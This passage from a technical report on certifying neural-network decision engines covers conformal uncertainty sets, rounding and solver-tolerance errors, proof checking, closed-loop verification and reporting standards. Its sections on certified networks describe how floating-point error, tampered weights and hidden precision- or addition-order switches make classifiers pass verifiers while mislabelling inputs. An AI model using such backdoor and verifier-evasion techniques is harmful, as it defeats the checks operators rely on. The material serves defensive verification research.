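The selection problem is easier to avoid when the unknown quantity does not depend on the decision. Tomorrow's road costs, for instance, are roughly the same whichever route one lorry takes. The user can build a set C of plausible cost vectors before the solver runs, and the solver then picks the decision z with the lowest worst-case cost over that set:

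minimise over z: the largest value of g(z, u) for u in C

where g(z, u) is the cost of decision z if the true costs are u. If the true costs lie in C, no decision can cost more than its own worst case over C. This holds for all decisions at once, so it also holds for the one the solver picks. The limit can fail only if the true costs lie outside C, and with a conformal set that happens at most 10% of the time, whatever the solver does.

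Suppose route 1 has a predicted cost of 4.4, give or take 0.9, and route 2 has a predicted cost of 4.6, give or take 0.3. The worst cases are 5.3 and 4.9, so the solver picks route 2, with an upper bound of 4.9 on its cost. If the ranges are calibrated jointly, the bound for the chosen route holds on at least 90% of days on average. But if the solver picks route 2 on only 10% of days, the bound could fail on all of those days and the 90% average would still hold.

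Joint calibration is essential. If each of 1,000 roads has its own 90% range, about 100 ranges miss the true cost every day, and the solver tends to pick roads whose costs the model has underestimated. To calibrate jointly, the user scores each past day by its largest error on any road. This widens the ranges from 1.6 to 3.9 standard deviations either side of the prediction if the errors are independent and normal.

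The same approach does not work for a learned constraint, because the model's error varies from decision to decision. A set that protected all decisions at once would have to bound the largest of those errors, which a sample of random points cannot do.

### Shaping the set around the decision

The simplest procedure is to make a prediction, calibrate a box or ball around it, and then optimise. Many other shapes also contain the true value 90% of the time, and some lead to a lower worst-case loss. A method can therefore search for the shape that gives the best decisions, but this search creates another selection problem.

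Suppose a user calibrates 20 equally good set shapes on 99 cases and keeps the one that gives the lowest cost bound. Some of the 20 sets will be too small by chance, and these tend to give the lowest bounds. If the calibration errors were independent and the user always kept the set with the lowest coverage, its true coverage would average about 84% instead of 90%. Shapes calibrated on the same cases have related errors, so the drop in coverage would usually be smaller.

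The remedy is to choose the shape on one dataset and then recalculate its size on another. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, prove that this restores the full coverage guarantee for any method of choosing the shape. The second dataset played no part in that choice, so its cases and the new case are still exchangeable.

Their own sets have flat sides, and training adjusts the directions of those sides to lower the average worst-case cost. They compared these sets with several others, including their implementation of an end-to-end method from Yeh and colleagues (2024). That method uses a neural network to define a convex set and trains the network on the realised cost of the robust decisions. In one test, the engine divides a budget between two actions with uncertain costs. The figures are averages over 20 runs, with a coverage target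 of 90%.

| Set | Coverage | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | 90.2% | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Conformal ball | 90.2% | 0.178 | 0.034 |
| Yeh and colleagues' end-to-end set | 89.8% | 0.146 | 0.034 |
| Learned flat-sided set, same data reused | 90.5% | 0.064 | 0.034 |
| Learned flat-sided set, fresh calibration data | 89.8% | 0.054 | 0.032 |

With the learned set, the engine could guarantee a much lower cost than with the box, although the results varied widely between runs. But its regret was about twice as high. Training lowered the worst-case cost, which is the cost the engine can guarantee, but not the cost it usually incurs. A user who cares mainly about average cost would have done better with the plain box, which also takes almost no time to compute. Learning the flat-sided set took about 27 minutes per run, mostly because the team first gave an exact solver up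 to 30 minutes. The solver finished in only 3 of the 20 runs, and a faster approximation replaced it in the others.

Reusing the same data did no visible harm in this test, probably because a four-sided set is too simple to overfit 300 cases by much. Chen, Zhou and Zhu report that coverage can fall below the target when four quantities are uncertain instead of two. Using separate data for calibration leaves fewer cases for choosing the shape. Their theory suggests giving more data to learning than to calibration, but in their tests, coverage became unstable and sometimes too low when too few cases were left for calibration.

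Other recent methods adjust different features of the set. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) first selects the directions in which the set should offer protection, then calibrates its radius. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) treats the set's size as a trade-off, since a small set excludes the true value more often and a large one can lead to overly cautious decisions with high regret. A user who compares several sizes on the calibration data and keeps the one they prefer has again selected on that data, and needs either fresh cases or a guarantee that covers every size compared.

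## How can a valid proof fail in deployment?

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function. The proof can be valid and still not hold for the deployed engine, either because the engine is a program that rounds its numbers or because its model describes the world only roughly.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most non-whole numbers in *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It works out 1,000 + 1 as 1,001 and rounds that to 1,000, so the order of the operations matters:

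- (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 = 0
- (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 = 1

Real formats keep more digits, but the same thing happens with larger numbers. Neural networks often run in single precision, which uses 32 bits and keeps about seven digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) leaves it unchanged. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, computes this sum correctly and first fails in the same way at 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion.

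A network may add up hundreds of terms for each ReLU, and rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. The difference is usually tiny, but it can matter in a decision engine when two options are almost tied or when large numbers cancel and leave a small one. Near $20 million, single precision can store only even dollar amounts, so two plans that differ by 50 cents may appear to cost the same.

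### Breaking certified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to exploit floating-point error systematically against verified neural networks. They attacked MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier. They darkened an image to the point where the verifier still certified it but would not certify a version darker by less than one part in ten million. The solver then found the permitted perturbation that brought the classifier closest to a mistake. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to this perturbed image, staying within the certified set, until the running program misclassified it.

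One experiment tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs with each of five ways of computing the network's convolutions. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced an image that contradicted the certificate, 16 from digits and 66 from photographs. One fast convolution method, which has larger rounding errors than the others, produced such an image in half of its 64 cases.

Loose bounds gave some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so it never came close enough to the boundary for rounding to matter. That protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights, and they built a small network that CROWN certified but that failed under all five methods of convolution.

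These results matter for robustness margins because a search for the margin pushes the proof to the boundary, where such counterexamples lie. A user might therefore verify a margin of 0.1 but quote 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that quoting this smaller figure guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify its own rounding errors.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the risk of a false certificate depends heavily on who supplies the network. The certifier in this study uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap between two class scores by at most L·d. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier, and it computes in exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only for perturbations between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.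 It found none for the test images at the standard perturbation sizes of 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then tampered with the digit classifier's weights so that it adds a million to every output of its last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, but in single precision, rounding the large numbers loses the digits that carry the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a photograph classifier altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

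An operator who trains the network and leaves some slack below the certified margin is therefore unlikely to run into this problem by accident, but slack is not enough for an operator who buys the network. An engine that has not been tampered with might also resemble the tampered one if it adds and subtracts very large penalties.

In a study of deployed networks, Szász and colleagues hid a switch in a digit classifier. In one version, a neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The rest of the network behaves normally for one result and gives wrong labels for the other, so its accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

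Other versions of the switch respond to the order of addition. With one of them, the classifier running on a graphics processor was 0.11% accurate on images processed one at a time and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. The version that is hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it again. Working from left to right gives 512. If the large number comes first, rounding removes each 1 as the program adds it, and the result is 0.

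The team ran eight verifiers on these networks, including MIPVerify and two from the CROWN family. All eight detected the easiest order switch, but four missed the next one. All eight missed the hardest order switch and the precision switch, so they certified networks that can mislabel almost every input. The hardest order switch never activated in the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size that the team tried, so it shows that verifiers can miss such a flaw but isn't evidence that users are likely to encounter it.

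Several of these verifiers already round their bounds outwards, so the bounds are guaranteed to enclose the exact result. For the hardest switch, the exact result is 512 but the program may produce 0, and correct bounds around 512 can exclude that 0. Verifying in exact arithmetic would also miss it. Bound propagation is safe if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding.

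### Tolerances and large constants

MILP solvers also introduce error because they accept solutions that slightly violate a constraint or give an integer variable a value that is not quite whole. By default, Gurobi allows an error of 0.000001 in a constraint and 0.00001 in an integer variable.

Large constants magnify these tolerances. Suppose an engine switches a generator on or off with a binary variable a and the constraint

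output ≤ M·a

With M = 100,000, the solver may set a to 0.00001 and treat the generator as off, even though the constraint still lets the generator produce 1 MW. If M is set to the generator's real capacity of 500 MW, the error is at most 0.005 MW. The ReLU encoding contains the same kind of constraint, y ≤ u·a, so the tight limits that speed up verification also make it more accurate.

In a verifier, this looseness mostly adds impossible cases. The solver may then report a violation that the network cannot produce, but running the network on the reported input exposes the mistake. An error in the proved bound is harder to notice. When minimising, Gurobi stops once no reduced cost is below −0.000001. If a variable with that reduced cost could still rise by 100,000, the true minimum might be 0.1 lower than the reported bound.

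Szász and colleagues also repeated an earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues that targets numerical errors inside the verifier. The attack succeeded against MIPVerify and two other verifiers that rely on optimisation, but the verifiers that only propagate bounds detected the problem.

### Accounting for rounding

Weak duality can repair the solver's bound. Even approximate dual values give a valid bound, so a program can take the solver's dual values and recalculate the bound from them, rounding every step in the safe direction. The new bound is slightly looser but no longer depends on the solver's tolerances. Jia and Rinard consider conservative MILP solvers of this kind more practical than exact ones, which would have to perform millions of operations on fractions. The bounds on each ReLU would also have to be calculated with safe rounding.

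A conservative verifier must also allow for rounding in the network itself. That allowance holds only for a particular way of running the network, so switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a less precise chip can invalidate the proof. An exact solver's result applies only to a network evaluated in exact arithmetic, which the usual software libraries do not provide.

Another approach is to remove the rounding error from the network. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the program's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact result whatever the order of addition. This requires the operator to train a quantised network.

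Murray keeps the ordinary network and adds an allowance to the Lipschitz check. For perturbations of size ε, the check becomes

lead > L·ε + E

where the lead is the gap between the top score and a rival's, and E limits the effect of rounding both at the nominal input and everywhere in the perturbation set. If L is 2 and ε is 0.3, a lead of 0.7 passes with an allowance of 0.02 but not with one of 0.2. A larger L could not replace E, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

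The next table shows the share of test cases certified in single precision for four of the six classifiers tested. The last column uses a tighter allowance for rounding error, based on the error measured on each input with a double-precision run.

| Classifier | Ignoring rounding | With allowance | With measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
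| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The new check rejected every known false certificate and took a few milliseconds per input. Murray attributes the large loss on photographs to the size of the inputs relative to the perturbation, a ratio of 207 for photographs and 35 for characters. Network size does not explain the loss, because the 62-class network has the same architecture. An engine certified for small changes around large loads would probably have the same problem.

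ERAN is the only other public verifier that Murray knows of that accounts for rounding on networks of this size. In its standard single-precision mode, it certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. In 16-bit half precision, neither verifier certified anything.

Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines with no formal proof. The theory also assumes a particular treatment of very small numbers. The single-precision version of TensorFlow, a common library, replaces the smallest numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with a plain single-threaded program instead.

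### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs and may contain ordinary bugs. A user does not have to trust the verifier if it writes out a proof that a much simpler program can check. A counterexample serves as such a proof, because anyone can run the network on it, but proving that none exists takes more work.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Marabou solver that records its splits as a tree. At the end of each branch, the solver lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

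Take the earlier claim that f(z) = max(0, z) − 2 max(0, z − 0.5) never exceeds 0.6, with y₁ and y₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs. The proof splits on the first ReLU:

- If it is inactive, y₁ = 0. Twice the constraint y₂ ≥ 0 gives 2y₂ ≥ 0, so f = −2y₂ is at most 0.
- If it is active, y₁ = z. Adding y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ z − 0.5 gives 2y₂ ≥ z − 0.5, so f = z − 2y₂ is at most 0.5.

Both results contradict f > 0.6. The checker confirms that the split covers every case, then adds up the inequalities. It does no searching and can use exact fractions.

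Proofs for real networks are long, partly because Marabou records and justifies every tighter limit it derives on a ReLU, although most of these limits turn out to be unnecessary. On collision-avoidance networks for drones, with 300 ReLUs each, an average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, and 57 of 180 queries ran out of memory.

Isac and colleagues shorten the proofs by working backwards from each contradiction and keeping only the limits it depends on. They can then drop more limits if the contradiction would still hold with a looser bound. In the active case above, f is at most 0.5 but a bound of 0.6 would be enough, so they can drop any limit whose removal would raise the bound by no more than 0.1.

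On the collision-avoidance networks, one version of this method cut the average proof to about 53,000 lists and the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but added 8% to the verification time. Working backwards alone prevented every memory failure and raised the number of queries solved from 123 to 151. Across six benchmarks, proofs shrank by 37% to 82%.

The networks were small because this version of Marabou handles larger ones poorly. One query sometimes failed the proof check, which the team attributes to numerical instability in the solver. A user without a checker would have had no warning. But the proofs assume exact arithmetic, so even a checked proof does not cover rounding in the program that runs the network.

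### Disturbances and physics outside the model

None of these remedies helps if the proof concerns the wrong problem. In the supplier example, the decision margin of 1 assumes that supplier B always charges 3. If B cuts its price to 1.5, A is no longer the cheapest, even though the index has not changed.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition between verifiers for neural networks that control physical systems. One benchmark shows that leaving out a disturbance can change the result. Every second, a pilot receives advice from a set of small networks on whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and may respond with any of several accelerations. Some tools cannot handle this choice, so the organisers let them assume a fixed response. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that a pilot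 who always picks the middle acceleration stays clear of the other aircraft for ten seconds, but found a violation for a pilot who always picks the worst one.

The model of the system can also leave out some of its physics. A certificate for DC power flow covers active power only. Suppose it proves that no permitted demand puts more than 98 MW on a line rated at 100 units. If the line also carries 30 units of reactive power, its total load is

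√(98² + 30²) ≈ 102.5

and the line is overloaded. An operator who can show that reactive power never exceeds 30 units could certify a limit of 95 MW instead, because √(95² + 30²) is about 99.6. The operator would need a further allowance for errors in the active power itself, which the DC model only approximates.

### Decisions that change the next input

Many of these decision systems run repeatedly, and each decision affects the next problem the system has to solve. A certificate for one decision does not automatically extend to a sequence of them.

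Suppose an engine manages a warehouse where daily demand lies between 10 and 30 units. Each morning it orders 20 units plus half the shortfall from a target stock of 50, or minus half the excess, and the delivery arrives overnight. If the stock is s in the morning and demand is d, the next morning's stock is

s − d + 20 + (50 − s)/2 = s/2 + 45 − d

A verifier proves that the warehouse meets the day's demand from any stock between 45 and 55. The proof is correct, but it does not cover most of the next morning's possible stock levels, which range from 37.5 to 62.5.

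A proof for every future day needs a range that the system never leaves, known as an *invariant set*. Here the range from 30 to 70 works, because a stock of 30 followed by the highest demand leads back to 30, and a stock of 70 followed by the lowest demand leads back to 70. Since 30 units always cover a day's demand, checking a single day over this range proves that the warehouse never runs out.

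When nobody knows an invariant set, a verifier can use *reachability analysis* to calculate the range of possible states one step at a time, but small overestimates can build up quickly. From a stock of 45 to 55, the engine orders between 17.5 and 22.5 units, with larger orders for lower stocks. An analysis that lets stock and order vary independently gives a range of 32.5 to 67.5 for the second morning and 13.75 to 86.25 for the third, so it can no longer rule out a shortage. The true range on the third morning is 33.75 to 66.25.

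Closed-loop verifiers are designed to preserve such connections while tracking the controller and the physical system together. In the 2026 competition, four tools were tested on twelve benchmarks. Some of the networks were trained to imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, so these networks are optimisation proxies running in a loop. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the properties.

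| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, braking car ahead | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | not reported | no proof |

CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor property by dividing the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach proved it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's calculated range grew until it was useless, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. Balancing a pole on a cart was also hard to verify, probably because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and each step adds some overestimation. CORA verified it with the starting ranges shrunk to 40% of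 their width.

Robust training made verification easier, as it did for power-flow proxies. But no network had more than a thousand neurons, and no controller had more than 12 inputs, whereas a proxy for a large grid may have hundreds of inputs. The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

The result can also depend on how often the controller updates its output. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Both results can be right because they describe different systems.

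### Certifying against an explicit world model

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to make such assumptions explicit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a £59 million budget and describes *proof certificates*, arguments that a computer can check efficiently. Each certificate shows that a controller and a mathematical model of its surroundings together meet a specification.

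In the warehouse example, the world model would be the rule for the next morning's stock and the assumption that demand is between 10 and 30. The specification would require the warehouse to meet demand every day, and the certificate would be the range from 30 to 70. The world model only has to include everything that can really happen, without predicting demand exactly, which is why ARIA asked researchers for models that "soundly over approximate" their subject.

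ARIA (2024) announced the original three-part plan when it launched the first £3.5 million funding call. Researchers would build the modelling language and proof tools, a machine-learning team would develop AI that could use them, and other teams would apply the result to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The AI would act as a *gatekeeper*, and the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such verifiable frameworks.

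ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in 2025, before choosing a team for its £18 million main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the skills the team was supposed to develop would soon be available without its work.

The revised thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million to the tools. Its author, Ammann, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and formally verified software has already withstood attacks in tests on real systems. Energy dispatch, transport and supply chains are still listed as later applications.

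The thesis also suggests that direct proofs will probably not always be possible for systems such as a neural network that controls a power grid. It recommends learned certificates, in which one network generates a candidate for a mathematical object that implies safety, and a small trusted program checks it. An invariant set is a simple example, since finding one may be hard but checking it takes a single step.

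Ammann argues that if AI can produce such proofs in large numbers, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to inspect. The programme therefore also funds tools to help them find hidden assumptions, and plans *run-time monitoring* to check whether observations still fit the world model. In the warehouse, a monitor would raise an alarm when demand reached 35. A certified system could then switch to a backup controller, but the proof would have to cover the switch too.

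The programme runs until the end of 2027, and most of what it has reported so far is preparation. ARIA lists more than twenty theory projects, including one on verifying neural networks and another on certificates for systems with random behaviour. The work closest to a decision engine is in pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, that team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising applications. The team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners, but ARIA does not report any certified system in operation.

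## What should a report of a robustness margin contain?

People can inspect the assumptions behind a proof only if the vendor writes them down. A buyer who reads that an engine has a certified margin of 0.1 usually can't rerun the solver to check it. The margin might be for a different property than the buyer expects, a narrower set of inputs, or a program other than the one in service. A reporting protocol should therefore require vendors to state which property, inputs and program the margin covers.

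### The claim

The report should first state the property being certified, including any number in its definition. "Robust to load changes of 5%" could mean that the dispatch stays the same, that no line overloads or that the excess cost stays below $1,000. If the cost includes penalties for broken constraints, the report should also state the penalty rates, because with a low rate a dispatch that overloads a line can still look nearly optimal.

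A report should define the perturbation set with a formula, because "up to 5%" is ambiguous. For example, if two towns each use 100 MW and a common factor scales both loads, the loads stay equal. If each load varies separately, one town can use 10 MW more than the other, and the difference may overload a line between them.

The vendor should also list what stays fixed, such as fuel prices and the layout of the grid, and state whether the margin covers the engine misreading its input or conditions changing after the decision. The supplier example showed that this choice alone can change the margin.

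A certificate for one forecast does not cover the next. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), calls such properties local. Global properties cover every permitted input and are easier to define when the inputs have a meaning outside the network. Electrical loads have such a meaning, so a vendor of dispatch software can at least state a global property, although proving it takes more computation than proving a local one.

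### The program and the verifier

The vendor should then identify the program that the proof covers, including its weights, software version, processor, number format and batch size. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would reveal any later change to the weights. Without these details, a buyer could run certified weights in a setting where they behave differently, as the digit classifiers with a hidden switch did.

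Repair layers are part of the program too. In the proxy that Chen and colleagues verified, the running code uses a binary search to find the shift that balances supply and demand, and stops once the remaining error is below a numerical tolerance, while their MILP requires an exact balance. The difference is probably trivial, but a reader can't confirm that because the study doesn't give the tolerance.

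Tolerances can even reverse a result. The small network from earlier outputs its input z when z is between 0 and 0.5, so it is true that the output never exceeds 0.4 when z is between 0 and 0.4. But a checker that lets z exceed its limit by 0.0001 would accept z = 0.4001 as a counterexample, so the same claim could have both a correct proof and an accepted counterexample.

The rules of the annual verifier competition used to allow this in principle. The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run each one in a fixed version of the same software.

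The entry for the verifier should give its version, settings, hardware and time limit, all of which affect how many cases it settles. If someone later finds a bug in that version, users can trace the certificates it may have affected. The vendor should also state whether a separate program has checked the proofs.

### Undecided cases

Suppose a vendor runs a verifier on 200 forecasts at four radii and gets these results:

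| Radius | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 2 | 8 |
| 2% | 176 | 6 | 18 |
| 5% | 130 | 24 | 46 |
| 10% | 62 | 70 | 68 |

At a radius of 5%, the vendor has proved that 65% of the cases are robust. Counting undecided cases as robust would raise the figure to 88%. Leaving them out of the total would raise it to 84%, which is also misleading because the hardest cases are the most likely to time out. The true share is between 65% and 88%, and a reader can work out both limits if the vendor reports how many cases were proved robust, found not robust and left undecided.

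When the solver searches for the worst violation, the vendor should report both the largest violation found and the proved upper bound, because neither alone shows the gap between them.

If the solver ran several times on the same problem, the most useful figures are the largest violation found and the lowest upper limit proved. Suppose two runs find violations of 6 and 10 MW and prove upper limits of 30 and 50 MW. The worst violation is then between 10 and 30 MW, whereas averaging would give the wider range of 8 to 40 MW.

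### Margins over many cases

A *margin curve* shows the share of cases proved robust at each radius. For the 200 forecasts, it falls from 95% at a radius of 1% to 31% at 10%. A second curve shows the share of cases with no known violation, which falls from 99% to 65% over the same range. The true share of robust cases at each radius lies between the two curves.

A mean margin can hide the weakest cases. One engine might have a certified margin of 10% on nine forecasts and 0 on the tenth, for a mean of 9%, while another has 6% on all ten. Errors of 3% are provably harmless on all ten forecasts for the second engine but on only nine for the first, although the first has the higher mean. The mean also depends on the largest radius the vendor tested, because the margin of a case that is still robust at that radius is unknown.

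Reporting the lower tail avoids both problems. In the table, 95% of forecasts have a certified margin of at least 1%, and this figure does not depend on how large the best margins are. If the 200 forecasts are an independent random sample of those the engine will receive, the Clopper–Pearson method gives 95% confidence that at least 91% of future forecasts will have a certified margin of 1% or more.

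The vendor should also check that the worst case never shrinks as the set grows, and carry each bound it finds forward to the larger sets. If a verifier proves a case at one radius but finds a violation at a smaller one, at least one result is wrong.

Chen and colleagues' searches fail this check on both the 300-bus and 1,354-bus grids. On the larger grid, when the solver started from the reference loads, the largest gap it found fell from $371,525 for the 5% set to $353,196 for the 10% set.

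### Probabilistic claims

A report claiming that an engine fails on less than 0.1% of inputs should give the sample size, number of failures and confidence level, so that a reader can recalculate the limit. The vendor should also disclose every earlier test, including tests of abandoned versions, because anyone who repeats a test often enough will eventually pass it.

The report should describe the sampling distribution by stating the period, place and conditions that the sample represents. It should also state whether the vendor tested random inputs or decisions that the solver returned, since Thind and colleagues found that good coverage of random inputs is weak evidence of good coverage of the solver's decisions.

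The vendor should separately list the data used to train the model, tune the settings and calibrate the result, and give the number of cases in each set. If the same cases are used for both tuning and calibration, the chosen settings may have performed well on those cases by luck.

Coverage by subgroup shows whether the method performs badly on some group, such as stormy days, despite a good average. The vendor has to choose the groups in advance and report the number of cases in each, with a confidence limit for small groups. If a forecast range misses the true demand on 2 of 19 stormy days, the observed miss rate is 11%, but the true rate could be as high as about 30% at 95% confidence.

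Calibration goes out of date, so the report should state when to repeat it. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the operator reviews forecasts in blocks of 100. If misses are independent, a rule to recalibrate after 18 or more misses in a block would give a false alarm in about 1% of blocks. If a change in the weather raised the miss rate to 25%, the rule would detect it in about 96% of blocks. Misses in successive hours tend to cluster, so hourly forecasts need longer blocks or a higher threshold. Retraining the model should trigger recalibration immediately.

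### Why not a single score?

A report should state the proof result and the estimated probability of failure separately, even though a vendor may want to combine them into one robustness score. Suppose a verifier finds a demand pattern that overloads a line, while 3,000 random patterns cause no overload. The property does not hold for every pattern in the set, but with 95% confidence it fails on less than about 0.1% of patterns drawn in the same way.

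An operator who expects only ordinary variation might accept that risk, but one who worries that an attacker could alter the load readings should not. Averaging the proof's score of 0 with the test's score of 99.9 gives about 50, which helps neither operator.

A proof and an estimated failure rate can become invalid for different reasons. A change in the weather may invalidate the estimate, but the proof would still cover every input in its set. If loads move outside that set, the proof no longer applies, although the estimate may still be valid if the test sampled a wider range. An operator given only a single score for both could not tell which had become invalid.

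A report can still combine a proof and a probability in one statement, as in the claim about 91% of future forecasts, if it keeps their roles separate. The proof covers every small change to a given forecast, and the probability accounts for which forecasts arrive.

### A sample report

The form below describes Chen and colleagues' proxy for the 300-bus grid. A dash marks a detail that the study doesn't state.

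| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Engine | Optimisation proxy for DC optimal power flow, 300-bus benchmark grid |
| Property | Excess cost over the cheapest dispatch stays within a limit |
| Penalty per MW of line overload | — |
| Perturbed | Loads only, which the proxy reads correctly |
| Fixed | Generation costs, generator and line limits, grid layout |
| Perturbation set | Each load is its reference value times (a + b), where a is common to all loads and within u of 1, and b is separate for each load and within 5% of 0 |
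| Network size and checksum | — |
| Number format and software in use | — |
| Repair layer | Clamp, then a uniform shift found by binary search |
| Tolerance of the repair layer | — |
| Verifier | Gurobi 10.0, compact formulation |
| Solver tolerances | — |
| Hardware and time limit | 16 threads on Intel Xeon 6226 processors, 6 hours |
| Runs | Five random seeds, combined as a geometric mean |
| Results of individual runs | — |
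| Independent check of the proofs | — |
| Probabilistic claim | None |

The results require a regret limit. The study doesn't set one, so the last two columns use $600,000 and $1 million as illustrations.

| Common change, u | Found bound | Proved bound | Limit $600,000 | Limit $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $546,038 | same | proved | proved |
| 1% | $564,263 | same | proved | proved |
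| 2% | $572,464 | same | proved | proved |
| 5% | $651,164 | same | violated | proved |
| 10% | $651,164, from the 5% set | $3.82 million | violated | undecided |
| 20% | $651,164, from the 5% set | $9.29 million | violated | undecided |

For a limit of $600,000, the certified margin is 2% and the true margin is less than 5%. For a limit of $1 million, the certified margin is 5%, and no search found a violation even at 20%.

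"Same" means the two bounds agree within the solver's stopping tolerance. By default, Gurobi stops when they differ by less than 0.01%, which would be about $65 for the 5% set. That is too little to affect any result in the table.

The missing penalty rate matters more. A gap of $650,000 could come from overloads totalling about 650 MW if the penalty were $1,000 per MW, but from only 65 MW if it were $10,000 per MW. An operator would respond very differently to those two cases. Chen and colleagues had less reason to publish these details than a vendor certifying a product would, because they were comparing ways to solve the verification problem.

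### What official documents ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to this protocol. It allows for three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A *stability criterion*, which tests whether the output stays the same, must define at least the input domain, the output values and the expected property. To compare networks, a user must apply the same criterion to the same task and domain. The standard also allows the open-ended question "what is the largest stable domain?", which amounts to asking for a robustness margin.

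That minimum does not include the program's arithmetic or the verifier's time limit. For networks that predict numbers, the standard favours a *sensitivity criterion*, which limits how much the output varies. Neither criterion measures how far the cost of a decision exceeds the lowest achievable cost, so a regret margin needs its own definition. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard as current.

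The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers the whole life of a system. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, including robustness tests, configuration control and performance monitoring. It suggests that regulators ask whether validation covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect drift in the data. These questions correspond to the protocol's entries for the perturbation set and recalibration.

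The same paper proposes that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all their output. Similar reasoning would favour verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check.

Much of EASA's material is still in draft. Its concept paper on machine learning reached Issue 02 in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA opened Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, to ten weeks of comments, and it still listed the issue as a proposal in its September paper. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes this proposal as the first of two stages. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives, but that no regulatory guidelines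 yet specify the tools and methods for meeting them.

According to EASA's summary of a 2023 report, EASA and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The methods provided evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The report recommends no specific tool, and according to the summary, more research is needed on scaling the methods to models with many inputs. A proxy for a large grid with hundreds of loads is one such model.

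*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) verifies that a network's estimates of remaining life are stable and that they move only in the expected direction as an input rises (monotonicity). To make this practical, the study reduces global properties to a representative set of inputs. A vendor who does the same should publish that set, because the proofs may not cover inputs outside it.

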